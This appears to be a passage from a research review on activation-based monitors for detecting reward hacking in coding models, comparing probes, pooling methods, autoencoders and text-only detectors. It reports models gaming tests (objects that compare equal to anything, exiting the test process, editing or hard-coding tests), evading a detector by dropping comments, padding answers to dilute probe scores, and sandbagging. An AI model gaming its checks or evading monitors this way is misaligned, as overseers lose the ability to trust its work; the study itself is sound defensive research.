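Nothing in this loss refers to hacking, so training adds a behaviour loss. Let y_t be 1 if token t belongs to a passage that adopts, develops or carries out an exploit, and 0 if it does not. The monitor's score is s_t = σ(z_{t,0}), the sigmoid of the first number in the macrostate, and the full loss is

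L = L_pred − λ · average over t of [y_t log s_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − s_t)],

with λ = 0.1. The prediction loss encourages the macrostate to retain whatever helps to predict how the model's internal state will develop, while the behaviour loss reserves one of its numbers for hacking.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the monitor and applied it to 553 responses from the later model, 278 of which contained a hack. The AUROC was 0.995 for tokens and 0.997 for whole responses, with each response scored by its twentieth-highest token score. When they flagged every response with at least 20 tokens scoring above 0.7, the monitor caught all 278 responses with hacks and also flagged 14 of the 275 honest ones.

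Some of those 14 alarms look justified. One response commits to the always-equal exploit in its reasoning but ends before giving an answer, so the labelling rules, which search only the answer, found nothing. Another patches the test report in its final answer but is still labelled honest. Others are clear mistakes. In one, the monitor responded mainly to sentences in which the model denied using an exit hack.

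The token score is harder to interpret because it leaves out the most difficult tokens. Ustaomeroglu and Qu excluded passages that only consider a hack, and suspicious passages in responses labelled honest. Most of the remaining 827,627 non-hacking tokens are probably ordinary problem-solving, which is easy to distinguish from a plan to exit the test process. Suppose a probe ranked 95% of the non-hacking tokens below the hacks and ranked the other 5% at random. Its AUROC would be 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975, even though it would do no better than chance on the 5% that mattered most.

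### Linear probes trained on the same text

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also trained a logistic regression and a difference-of-means direction on the same synthetic text and activations, using up to 120,000 tokens from each class. RET outperformed both methods on tokens and on whole responses. They report AUROC for versions of RET, but compare it with the linear methods using precision–recall curves and counts at fixed thresholds.

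A probe can do badly at a fixed threshold either because it ranks hacks poorly or because the threshold does not suit the new text. For whole responses, Ustaomeroglu and Qu set each linear method's threshold so that it flagged the same share of non-hacking synthetic tokens as RET did, 0.265%. When they trained models with a direct penalty on RET's score, RET flagged none of the known hacks at its old threshold but still ranked tokens well, with a token AUROC of at least 0.992. RET also does better than the linear methods on the precision–recall curve for tokens, which covers a range of thresholds, so at least some of its advantage comes from better ranking.

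The logistic regression nevertheless seems to be a good detector. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu used it to reduce the reward for hacking during training, hacking stayed near zero for 720 steps in three runs, about as good a result as RET's. They then ran the 553 labelled responses through the trained models, and the logistic regression still flagged nearly all the hacks with few false alarms. Because the probe was trained on another model's invented hacks, its success suggests that hacking is close to linearly decodable in these models.

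The probes were also used to steer the model by changing its activations while it wrote. Without steering, 24 of 64 responses contained a hack. When applied only to high-scoring tokens at the same moderate strength, both RET and the logistic regression reduced this to zero and left the same number of correct solutions. At higher strengths, RET left more correct solutions.

The difference-of-means direction did much worse. It also flagged ordinary text, and a training run that used it to adjust the reward collapsed within 90 steps. One possible reason is that this method gives weight to every average difference between the two classes, including irrelevant ones such as how much of each class is code. Logistic regression can learn to ignore differences that do not help separate the classes.

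### Contrasting sentences from other domains

An April 2026 experiment used much less information about the hacks. The experimenters trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on LeetCode programming problems, in an environment where each model could rewrite the function that tested its code. After training, Phi hacked 99.9% of the test problems and Llama hacked 78.9% when they had access to that function.

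The experimenters built the probe from 80 pairs of sentences about taking shortcuts, none of them about coding. In one pair, the speaker earns credit for closing support tickets. In the first sentence, the speaker plans to close them without fixing anything and let the problems come back as new tickets. In the second, the speaker concludes that the credit exists because fixing problems is the goal. The two sentences in each pair have similar length and grammar. The experimenters also wrote 80 pairs for deception and 80 for evaluation awareness, the recognition that a task is a test.

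They turned each set of pairs into a direction as follows:

1. They ran 60 of the pairs through the model and recorded the activations h at layers 60 to 75% of the way through it. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, these are about layers 17 to 21.
2. At each layer, they subtracted the activation for the honest sentence from the activation for the shortcut sentence and averaged over the pairs: v = (1/60) Σᵢ [h(sᵢ⁺) − h(sᵢ⁻)].
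3. They projected the activations from each coding rollout onto v, giving a score proportional to v·h.

Subtracting one sentence's representation from the other's in each pair removes much of what they have in common. If both sentences are about support tickets, the model's representation of tickets should mostly cancel. Averaging over 60 pairs on varied subjects should also reduce the effect of accidental differences in wording, leaving something closer to the concept of a shortcut. Researchers had earlier used generic contrast pairs to detect sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave when they encounter a trigger.

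The shortcut direction separated hacking rollouts from others with an AUC of 0.970, while control directions scored 0.51 to 0.57, close to chance. The direction came from 60 pairs of sentences that don't mention code and share few words with hacked programs, so the result is hard to attribute to shared vocabulary.

The strength of this evidence depends on which token the activations come from. At the last token of the prompt, the model has not yet written anything, so all rollouts of that prompt from the same checkpoint have the same activation. A probe applied to that activation could not distinguish hacks from honest answers among these rollouts. It could still get a high AUC by detecting problems on which the model tends to hack, or later checkpoints, in which hacking is more common. Activations from the answer can differ between rollouts, but ruling out those explanations would still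 require comparing rollouts of the same problem from the same checkpoint.

The other two directions were much weaker. Deception scores rose only modestly as the models learned to hack, and they overlapped heavily between hacking and non-hacking rollouts. Evaluation-awareness scores rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and stayed nearly flat in Llama. The deception result is a little surprising, because one of the deception pairs is about creating an illusion of correctness so that an evaluator accepts the output, which is close to what these hacks do. But other deception pairs are about concealing intentions, which these hacks do not require.

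The shortcut direction was also useful in training, even though training could favour hacks that it missed. The experimenters discounted the learning signal from successful rollouts with a high shortcut score. Hacking fell from 99.9% to 24.9% in Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 15.1% in Llama. With a penalty from a language-model judge instead, the rates were 31.6% and 23.6% respectively. Phi-4-mini's rate of proper solutions rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. In an environment where the models could not edit the tests, the same method had little effect on their coding ability. A direction that only tracked how far training had progressed would probably not have produced these gains, because it would have discounted honest solutions just as heavily.

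Meek and colleagues derived a direction from a model's references to rules. They gave Qwen3.5-27B a list of principles against reward hacking, had it work on 73 tasks, and used a judge model to find the sentences in its reasoning that cited the principles. For each rollout, they subtracted the average activation over the rest of the reasoning from the average over these sentences, then averaged these differences across rollouts. They removed the principles' code names, such as "ARH1", so that the direction would not just encode those strings. The method needs no labelled hacks, but it requires the monitored model to cite the principles in its reasoning.

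The rule-based direction has some connection with hacking, because reasoning in which the model declined to hack lay closer to the rule-citing end. But it may have more to do with obeying rules in general. Meek and colleagues used a tool called the J-lens to list the words most closely associated with each direction. The words for the rule-based direction included "compliance", "refuse" and "disclaimer", while those for the direction built from labelled hacks included "trick" and "disguised". If a model hacked without considering the rules, its activations might barely move along the rule-based direction. That would matter more for detection than for steering, and Meek and colleagues built the direction for steering.

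### Contrast-consistent search

Unsupervised probing of language models began with Burns, Ye and colleagues, who introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS takes a yes-or-no question and creates two versions of it, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". The probe assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Since exactly one of the answers is right, training minimises

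loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

averaged over questions. The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the minimum stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything. Nobody has to provide the right answers.

CCS could in principle be used to detect reward hacking. A developer could show the model each finished program, ask whether it games the tests, append "Yes" and "No" in turn, and look for a direction in the activations that scores the two answers consistently. Apparently no one has published a test of this. Jiang and colleagues' comparison of monitors on HackTrace, for instance, includes no unsupervised probe.

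There is good reason to doubt that CCS would work reliably. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that the CCS loss does not single out knowledge. For any feature of a question that is either present (k = 1) or absent (k = 0), a probe with p⁺ = k and p⁻ = 1 − k achieves zero loss, because the squared difference [k − (1 − (1 − k))]² and the minimum of k and 1 − k are both 0. The feature might be whether a program defines a class, which has nothing to do with whether the program cheats. A linear probe can represent only features that are linear in the activations, but in practice CCS still sometimes found features other than knowledge.

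Results on ordinary questions are also uneven. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) tests CCS on nine datasets with Llama-2-7B, using 30 random starting points, and finds that it does not reliably reach a good solution on all of them. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), CCS reached 67% on school mathematics (GSM8K), 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca, compared with 77%, 91% and 68% for a newer unsupervised method. Even these scores are generous to CCS, because they come from the best layer and the better end of the probe, as the CCS loss does not determine which end means "true". When the two answers are equally common, choosing the better end guarantees at least 50%, so the Alpaca score is barely above the minimum.

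### Clusters and features found without labels

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also trained a version of RET with only the prediction loss. They ran the later model's responses through this encoder, sorted the macrostates into 64 clusters by similarity, and merged these into 12 groups. GPT-5.6 then named the clusters after reading sample passages from each, without seeing any labels for hacking.

Some of the clusters matched recognisable stages of a hack. In one response, the model starts with mathematical reasoning, moves on to thinking about the evaluator, and ends by writing an object that compares equal to anything, and its tokens fall into different clusters along the way. To measure the overall match with hacking, Ustaomeroglu and Qu used labelled validation responses to select the clusters in which more than half of the labelled tokens belonged to hacks. On the test responses, the selected clusters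 contained 93.3% of all hacking tokens. Hacking tokens made up 72.0% of the labelled tokens in these clusters, compared with about 8% of labelled tokens overall. These figures imply that the selected clusters also contained about 3% of the non-hacking tokens.

This encoder was trained without labels, but more than half of its synthetic training texts were hacks, chosen to match the exploits in the environment. An encoder trained on ordinary coding transcripts might have represented hacks less separately. The clustering used the later model's responses, so a developer could not have prepared these clusters before the model began to hack.

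Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test the groups as a detector. One of the hack-associated groups also covers legitimate concerns about output format, so a detector based on these groups could flag an honest model for considering a trailing newline. It could also miss the line that carries out an exit hack, because code that exits the test process often falls in a group for writing out the final answer, which is not hack-associated. Adding hacking labels to the encoder's training raised the capture rate to 98.5% and the share of hacking tokens in the selected groups to 81.1%.

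Someone has to label the clusters before they can be used, but this may take very few examples. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) sorts responses into two clusters by their gradients, which describe how a model's output would respond to small changes in its weights. A strong language model then identifies the honest cluster from the 16 most typical examples of each. On mathematics problems, the cluster labelled honest consistently contained a higher share of honest responses, across several stages of training and four random starting points. More elaborate clustering methods made little difference. Thus 32 examples were enough to label the clusters, but the result does not show that activations would separate as neatly as gradients.

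Methods of this kind can also find hacks that nobody had anticipated. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent trained for a multiplayer game that paid 0.02 points for each message sent during movement phases. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that changed during training. One feature tracked duplicate messages, a predictable way to collect the points. They then found that the agent had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Keyword searches confirmed both trends. Once the researchers knew what to search for, they could have detected the behaviour from the text alone, so the features were useful for discovering it.

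### Comparisons with oracle probes

Ustaomeroglu and Qu provide the best available comparison of training with and without labelled examples of the model's own hacks. They trained four RET monitors, one for each combination of training data (the synthetic text or the later model's own labelled responses) and activation source (the original model or the later one), so the two kinds of training data can be compared on activations from the same model. All four monitors caught every hacked response in the test set, with similar numbers of false alarms, so the labelled examples brought little visible benefit at that threshold.

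The comparison somewhat favours the synthetic text. The environment had three known exploits, and Claude wrote about those same three, so the developers did not have to guess which exploits the later model would use. Every monitor caught all the hacks, so any advantage of the oracle would have been hard to detect. The test also covered only one training run and one random seed, and the two kinds of text provided different amounts of training data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu made the four-way comparison only for RET, so the loss from giving up labels could be larger for a linear probe.

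Labels made a much bigger difference on HackTrace, although the method without them was a prompted model rather than a probe. Jiang and colleagues asked an unmodified Qwen3-8B to judge the trajectories, and its within-problem AUROC was 0.785, against 0.987 for their best activation probe. Nearly all of the gap came from editable tests, where the prompted model scored only 0.672. On read-only tests it scored 0.995, practically level with the probes. A label-free probe would be worth building for its accuracy only if it beat this kind of prompting, but it could still be worth building for its speed.

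The headline figures are 0.995 for RET, 0.987 for Jiang and colleagues' oracle probe, and 0.970 for the shortcut direction. Their order means very little, because they come from different tasks and there is no reason to think the tasks are equally hard. The RET figure comes from comparing individual tokens pooled from all responses, after removing the ambiguous ones. Jiang and colleagues' figure comes from comparing whole trajectories on the same problem, and it includes failed hacks. The shortcut direction has to separate rollouts by much smaller models that learned to rewrite their own test function.

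The choice of measure can change a probe's score by more than the gaps between these figures. For one HackTrace probe, pooling all the problems instead of comparing answers to the same problem added 0.094, almost four times the gap between the shortcut direction and RET. Choices made before the final test can also inflate a probe's score. Wong and colleagues, for example, picked the layer with the highest AUROC on the same test data they used to report results. A proper ranking would require training all the methods for one model and scoring them on the same responses with the same labels.

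## Linear probes compared with more complex readers

Jiang and colleagues came close to such a comparison by testing several readers on the same activations, responses and labels. Averaging linear scores over a response gave a within-problem AUROC of 0.974. An attention head, which learns how much weight to give each token, reached 0.982, and averaging only the eight highest scores reached 0.987. These readers all score individual tokens linearly, so the differences come from how they combine the tokens.

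### Scoring tokens and combining the scores

A reader scores a whole response by scoring its tokens and then combining the scores, a step that researchers call pooling. Either step can be nonlinear.

A linear token score can detect two features that occur together. Suppose x is 1 if a program returns a fixed value, y is 1 if the task calls for a computed one, and each is otherwise 0. The score x + y − 1.5 is positive only when both are 1. But no linear score s can pick out the cases in which exactly one feature is present, because

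s(1, 0) + s(0, 1) = s(0, 0) + s(1, 1),

so the scores on the left cannot both be positive while those on the right are both negative. A small neural network has no such difficulty. Marks and Tegmark ran into a problem of this kind when the direction for truth reversed between "larger than" and "smaller than".

Averaging the token scores adds no nonlinearity, since

(1/n) Σᵢ (w·hᵢ + b) = w·h̄ + b,

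where h̄ is the average activation. It can, however, hide a short hack. Suppose a response has 600 tokens, of which the line `os._exit(0)` takes up eight. If those eight score 6 each and the rest score 0, the average is 48/600 = 0.08. An honest response that discusses the tests at length might score 0.1 at every token, and the average would then rank it as more suspicious than the hack.

Jiang and colleagues' MultiMax probe avoids this by ignoring most of the response. For each token i, let xᵢ be the normalised activations from layers 18 and 24, joined into one list of 8,192 numbers. Then

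uᵢ = w·xᵢ + b,

S = (1/8) Σ uᵢ, summed over the eight tokens with the highest uᵢ.

In the example, the hack now scores 6 and the honest response scores 0.1. But eight stray tokens are enough to cause a false alarm, for instance when the model considers exiting early and decides against it.

An attention head keeps the average but lets the weights vary:

S = Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ, with aᵢ = exp(q·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·xⱼ).

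The vector q, learned in training, sets each token's weight. If q·x is 5 for the eight tokens of the exit line and 0 elsewhere, each of the eight gets about 148 times the weight of any other token. Together they get two-thirds of the total weight, and the response scores about 4.

### One kind of score, five ways to combine it

Jiang and colleagues trained five such readers on the two layers that MultiMax uses. The table gives their within-problem AUROC for attempted hacks.

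| How the reader combines token scores | All tests | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 0.971 | 0.958 | 0.995 |
| Average | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.997 |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.982 | 0.974 | 0.997 |
| Highest average over 32 consecutive tokens | 0.983 | 0.976 | 0.997 |
| Average of the eight highest (MultiMax) | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |

On read-only tests, the choice of reader makes almost no difference. On editable tests, MultiMax scores 0.020 higher than the plain average, a gap that label errors probably can't explain. Its lead over attention is much less certain. When Jiang and colleagues trained both readers with five random seeds, MultiMax averaged 0.987 and attention 0.985.

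A linear probe can make up the difference by reading more layers. The ensemble of logistic regressions, which reads 22 layers, would have scored 0.989 at half its chosen size. Even at the chosen size, it catches slightly more hacks than MultiMax when one threshold applies to every problem (93% versus 92% with 1% false alarms, and 83% versus 79% with 0.1%). There is therefore little sign that a linear probe misses anything important on finished responses.

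The nonlinear readers have a clearer advantage on unfinished responses. With three-quarters of the final turn written, MultiMax scores 0.949 and attention 0.941, but the linear ensemble scores only 0.840. One reason may be that a new token can raise the average of the eight highest scores but never lower it, so later code cannot dilute an early sign of a hack. The ensemble also has a disadvantage unrelated to linearity, because it was trained on the last token of complete turns and is tested here on tokens in the middle of a program. Jiang and colleagues did not retrain any of the readers on partial text, so a linear probe trained on it might do better.

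No pooling rule is best in every case. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with editable tests, attention scored 0.939, MultiMax 0.920 and the best 32-token window 0.894, but whether attention or MultiMax scores higher also depends on the task.

Direct evidence about nonlinear token scores is more limited. RET outperformed a logistic regression trained on the same synthetic text, but it also uses earlier tokens when it scores the current one, so its advantage could come from its nonlinearity or from those earlier tokens.

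The choice of layer seems not to matter much, provided the reader can use some layers from the middle of the model. Wong and colleagues tried five layers of a 36-layer model and found that the 22nd worked best for coding and the 18th for medical chat and biographies. When Jiang and colleagues made all 36 layers available to their honesty-question probes instead of 12, the AUROC changed by at most 0.001.

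### Response length

Wong and colleagues also began with logistic regression, on either the average activation or the last token's activation. After early experiments, for which they report no figures, they abandoned both versions because the probes were highly sensitive to response length and models easily evaded them as responses grew longer during training.

In the exit example, if the model adds another 600 tokens that score 0, the hack's average falls from 0.08 to 0.04. A model that loses reward for a high average could therefore keep the hack and pad the response.

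The replacement passes each token's activation through a small neural network with 100 hidden units and combines the results with an attention head. Both steps are nonlinear, so its good results do not show which one helped. Wong and colleagues call it a multi-max attention probe, but it is different from the MultiMax in the table above. It takes the maximum over attention heads and has only one head, so in practice it is an attention probe.

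Better pooling did not make the probe safe to train against. Wong and colleagues trained a version of it on examples of deception from other tasks, then penalised the coding responses it flagged. Most training runs still ended in reward hacking.

### The Gemini probes

Both teams adapted probe designs that Kramár, Engels and colleagues developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Their work informed probes that Google now runs on Gemini. Their experiments test pooling under much harsher conditions than HackTrace does, although the task is not reward hacking and the probes read the user's prompt instead of the model's answer.

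Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, which they made by surrounding a request with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They chose a threshold for each probe using separate data, with a heavy penalty for false alarms on ordinary prompts.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
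|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within short windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The two linear probes are the most informative pair. Both learn their weights in the same way, by fitting the average score. The moving-average version then replaces the overall average with

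mⱼ = 0.5sⱼ + 0.5mⱼ₋₁,

where sⱼ is the score of token j, and takes the highest value of m. That change alone cuts the share of missed attacks from 99.1% to 1.7%, so the linear token scores did contain the signal and averaging had buried it. The cost is more false alarms, especially in harmless conversations about security that run over several turns, of which this probe flagged 75%.

Attention fails on long prompts for much the same reason as averaging does. In the earlier example, eight tokens that each counted 148 times as much as an ordinary token had two-thirds of the weight in a 600-token response. Among 900,000 tokens, they would have about 0.1% of the weight, and the score would fall from 4 to less than 0.01.

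Taking a maximum has the opposite problem, because longer texts have more chances to cause a false alarm. If each ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless 600-token text has a 0.06% chance of causing a false alarm, while a harmless 900,000-token text has a chance of about 59%. The MultiMax probe in the table flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts, and a version with 20 heads instead of the default ten flagged 82%.

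Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise design that computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. An attention probe trained on long prompts worked about as well, but cost 22 times as much to train.

Across all the test sets, weighted error was 6.2% for the linear average, 3.5% for attention and 2.6% for the selected design. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the prompts with an error of 2.0%, but cost far more. Sending Gemini only the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain gave a lower error than either method alone, though the uncertainty was wide.

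These results suggest that HackTrace understates how much pooling matters for coding agents. Its probes read a final turn of at most 600 tokens, whereas the trajectories of Meek and colleagues had up to 120 turns. A single overwritten test in a trajectory that long is much more like an attack hidden among repositories. Kramár and colleagues found that ordinary attention probes did very well on shorter material that resembles the training data.

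### Sparse autoencoders

Another way to make a reader more complex is to transform the activations before a linear classifier reads them. A sparse autoencoder, in its common form, computes

z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ) and ĥ = W_d z + b_d,

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h while keeping most entries of z at zero. Researchers use the method because the entries, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts.

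A weighted sum of an autoencoder's features is not a linear function of the original activation, so it can separate examples that a linear probe cannot. Suppose that hacks lie at h = 2 and h = −2 along some direction, and honest responses lie at h = 0. No single cut-off on h separates them, but the autoencoder features ReLU(h − 1) and ReLU(−h − 1) sum to 1 for the hacks and 0 for the honest responses.

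The transformation can also make hacks harder to detect. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations, so it may drop a faint pattern that contributes little to the reconstruction but would have helped the classifier.

The reward-hacking monitor in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* uses 8,000 features per layer and compresses them with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations that vary most. Accuracy rose on most layers as the number of combinations increased from 2 to 64 to 256, so the difference between the hack and control versions extended beyond the few combinations that vary most. The compression mixes the features, which makes them much harder to interpret.

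Wilhelm and colleagues do not report how a logistic regression on the raw activations performs, so their results cannot show whether the autoencoders improved detection. A fair test would train both classifiers on the same responses.

### Readers that produce text

A probe returns a number, which says nothing about why a response looks suspicious. Some newer readers turn activations into words. The simplest is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Meek and colleagues used to interpret their directions. As Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain, it amounts to a single linear map at each layer. The map J estimates how a change in an activation h would, on average, alter the model's last layer. The model's own output stage U then turns the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

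token scores = U·norm(Jh).

Jiang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the lens scores of 19 tokens. On read-only tests, it reached a within-problem AUROC of 0.988, compared with 0.978 for an attention head on the same responses. Cheating raised the scores of "hardcoded", "testData" and "expected" and lowered those of "candidate", "iterate" and "current". Apart from the normalisation, the regression is close to a linear probe whose weights a person can read. But 93% of the cheating solutions contained a code comment naming the shortcut, so the lens may have recovered words already in the code.

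Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May, produce whole descriptions. They consist of two language models that start as copies of the one under study:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recreate the activation.
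3. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the recreated activation is close to the original.

The method needs no labelled data. Training favours informative descriptions because leaving out important information makes the activation harder to recreate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, before its release. They found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and other methods supported the finding. In a test where agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, those with access to the descriptions did better than those relying on baseline methods.

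A verbaliser, which describes activations in words, is attractive for finding hacks that nobody anticipated, but its descriptions are weaker evidence about what a model represents. Training does not directly reward the descriptions for being faithful. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it may recover the code from an activation and identify the cheat by itself.

Written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If written reasoning does become less useful, readers of activations would become more valuable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards work that could help AI safety within 18 months.

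An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations. It is unrelated to an oracle probe. In principle, a developer could give it an activation from the middle of a program and ask whether the other model is trying to deceive the grader.

The released oracles are not ready for this. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested oracles for Qwen3 models on three tasks in which the nearby text did not contain the answer, and they scored at or near chance on all three:

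- Given activations from an arithmetic problem, before the model had written any of the answer, the oracle had to predict the answer. It produced the same handful of numbers whatever the problem.
- A model had changed its answer to suit the user's preference and then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle could not reliably distinguish this reasoning from reasoning that was not sycophantic.
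- A logic puzzle lacked a key piece of information, and the oracle could not identify what the model was confused about.

The sycophancy task is the closest to reward hacking, because the respectable reason given in the text is not the model's actual reason for choosing the answer. The oracles did better on tasks closer to their training, such as detecting an experimenter's subtle change to the activations before its effects appeared in the text.

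Much of an oracle's training is predicting the tokens around an activation, so it can appear to report a model's thoughts when it is only paraphrasing the nearby text. The same work calls this problem text inversion. Researchers could check for it by using tasks whose answers cannot be inferred from the surrounding text, and by asking the same questions without activations to see how much the oracle can answer from its own knowledge.

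## Whether the probe reads the visible cheat or something more

Text inversion is a problem for linear probes too. To continue a text, a model has to keep track of what it has already written, so a probe could get an excellent AUROC just by detecting strings such as `__eq__` or `os._exit`.

Part of this objection is simply mathematical. Once the text so far is fixed, so are the activations:

h_t = F(x₁, …, x_t; θ),

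where x₁ to x_t are the tokens of the prompt and the answer up to that point, and θ is the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the model could recompute h_t from the text. For a single model, then, no probe has access to information that the text and the weights lack. It can only benefit from the work the model has already done on the text.

So the claim that a probe reads more than the visible cheat needs a narrower meaning. It could mean that the probe outperforms detectors that use only the text, or that it responds before any of the exploit is written. Researchers have tried both tests on reward hacking, and neither has yet produced clear evidence that probes detect anything beyond what is in the text.

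### A near-perfect probe that added nothing

A small 2026 experiment shows that a high AUROC can mean little. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small open-weight model, to work out arithmetic expressions from left to right. A planted loophole made the grader also accept the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. For 25 − 12 − 18, the grader would accept 55 as well as the correct answer, −5.

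At first the model never found the loophole, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces. So the experimenter printed the wrong number in the prompt as the answer from an earlier attempt, added a worked example that copied such a number, and lengthened the expressions to eight terms so that the model often made mistakes when it calculated honestly. Within about five training steps, the model had stopped calculating and was copying the number from the prompt, which raised the hacking rate from 0 to 100% and cut true accuracy from 64% to 0.

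The experimenter then trained a logistic regression at each layer to separate hacked from honest answers, using different prompts for training and testing.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation over the answer | 0.998 |
| Probe on the first few tokens of the answer | 0.996 |
| Size of the answer, with no activations | 0.98 |
| Probability the model gave its own output | 0.91 |
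| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.565 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.54 |

The size of the answer is such a good predictor because adding all the numbers usually gives a larger result than adding some and subtracting others. An even simpler check, which needs no training, is a string match between the answer and the number printed in the prompt. It was right every time, slightly better than the probe.

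The shuffled labels test whether a probe is flexible enough to score highly by memorising arbitrary labels. This probe was not, so its score of 0.998 reflects a real difference between the two kinds of answer, but the control cannot identify that difference. The probe might detect large numbers, very short answers, or something closer to knowledge that the number is a copy. Any of these would give about the same score here.

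The experimenter also tried to produce a hack that would be harder to see. In a second version, the grader required at least four lines of working but never checked them, so the model could have written fake steps and then copied the number. The model never learned to do this. Its hacking rate reached 6% once and then fell, while its true accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. The model learned only the hack that was easy to see, so the experiment didn't produce one that might have needed a probe to detect.

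The experiment is too narrow to generalise much from. It covers one toy task and one tiny model, with a single training run and seed for each version, and the model cheated only when given a printed hint. Larger models write less obvious hacks, at least when the prompt permits them. In 8,945 HackTrace trajectories, Qwen3-8B wrote otherwise general code but added branches for the visible test inputs.

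### Text-only detectors on HackTrace

Jiang and colleagues compared their probes with several detectors that never use the model's activations as it writes. The table gives within-problem AUROC for attempted hacks.

| Detector | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the test file changed | 0.920 | 0.500 |
| 15 syntax features of edits to the test file | 0.988 | 0.500 |
| 7 features of the solution, such as copied outputs | 0.614 | 0.978 |
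| All 22 features together | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Weighted word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.946 | 0.967 |
| CodeBERT, a small language model for code | 0.981 | 0.945 |
| Unmodified Qwen3-8B, prompted to judge the files | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| MultiMax on activations | 0.981 | 0.997 |

The syntax features fall to exactly 0.500 on read-only tests because they describe changes to the test file. These tests can't be changed, so every trajectory gets the same score. The cheating is now in the solution, where it is easy to detect with a handful of other features, such as the number of expected outputs that appear literally in the code.

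Overall, the 22 features and MultiMax are too close to separate, though the features do slightly better on editable tests and MultiMax on read-only ones. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the hard-coded solutions can be detected from text alone. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose hacks are nearly all test edits, checking only whether the test file changed scores 0.942, slightly above the best activation probe at 0.939.

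The probe has a practical advantage when the same threshold must be used for every problem. At a 1% false-alarm rate across all the tests, MultiMax catches 92% of the shortcuts and the 22 features catch 75%. This gap gives little evidence about what the probe detects, because a learned summary of the text could have the same advantage over a few hand-written features.

HackTrace also could not easily have shown a large advantage for activations, because its labels come from the files and the test results. GPT-5.4 assigned most of the labels, and a simple rule assigned the rest. If Qwen3-8B had written a hack that looked exactly like an honest mistake, it would presumably have been labeled "honest", and a probe that correctly flagged it would have been counted as a false positive.

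Comments are the most obvious textual cue, since nearly all the read-only cheats include a comment describing the shortcut. The activation probes do not depend on these comments. Jiang and colleagues collected 3,463 passing solutions from models they had trained with reinforcement learning. An attention probe scored 0.989 on the full set and 0.980 on the 2,132 solutions that contained none of a list of telltale words such as "hardcode", "expected" and "cheat".

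A training experiment supports the same point more strongly. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a penalty based on the word-count detector. By step 240, that detector's AUROC on the model's own passing answers had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14. The model was still cheating, but it had largely stopped writing the comments. Of 344 shortcuts from late in training, the word-count detector scored 339 below 0.5, while an attention probe not used in this training flagged 96%.

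The experiment shows that the probe does not only read comments, but it may be recognising copied outputs rather than detecting the intention behind the code. The seven solution features scored 0.96 on the same late shortcuts, because deleting a comment does not hide an expected output that the program prints. The late shortcuts also came mostly from a few training runs.

### Removing the textual evidence

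Another approach is to remove the text that reveals the behaviour and measure how much of the probe's performance remains. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, does this for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), sycophancy and bias. The removed text included system prompts that asked for the behaviour and written reasoning that mentioned it. Researchers routinely filter out such text when they evaluate monitors that read a model's output, but they do so less often for probes.

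AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The experimenters also trained model organisms, which are models deliberately given a behaviour so that researchers can study it. These models showed the behaviour without ever stating it in words. On them, probes scored 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation. For sandbagging, the score dropped from 0.89 to 0.51, which is about chance.

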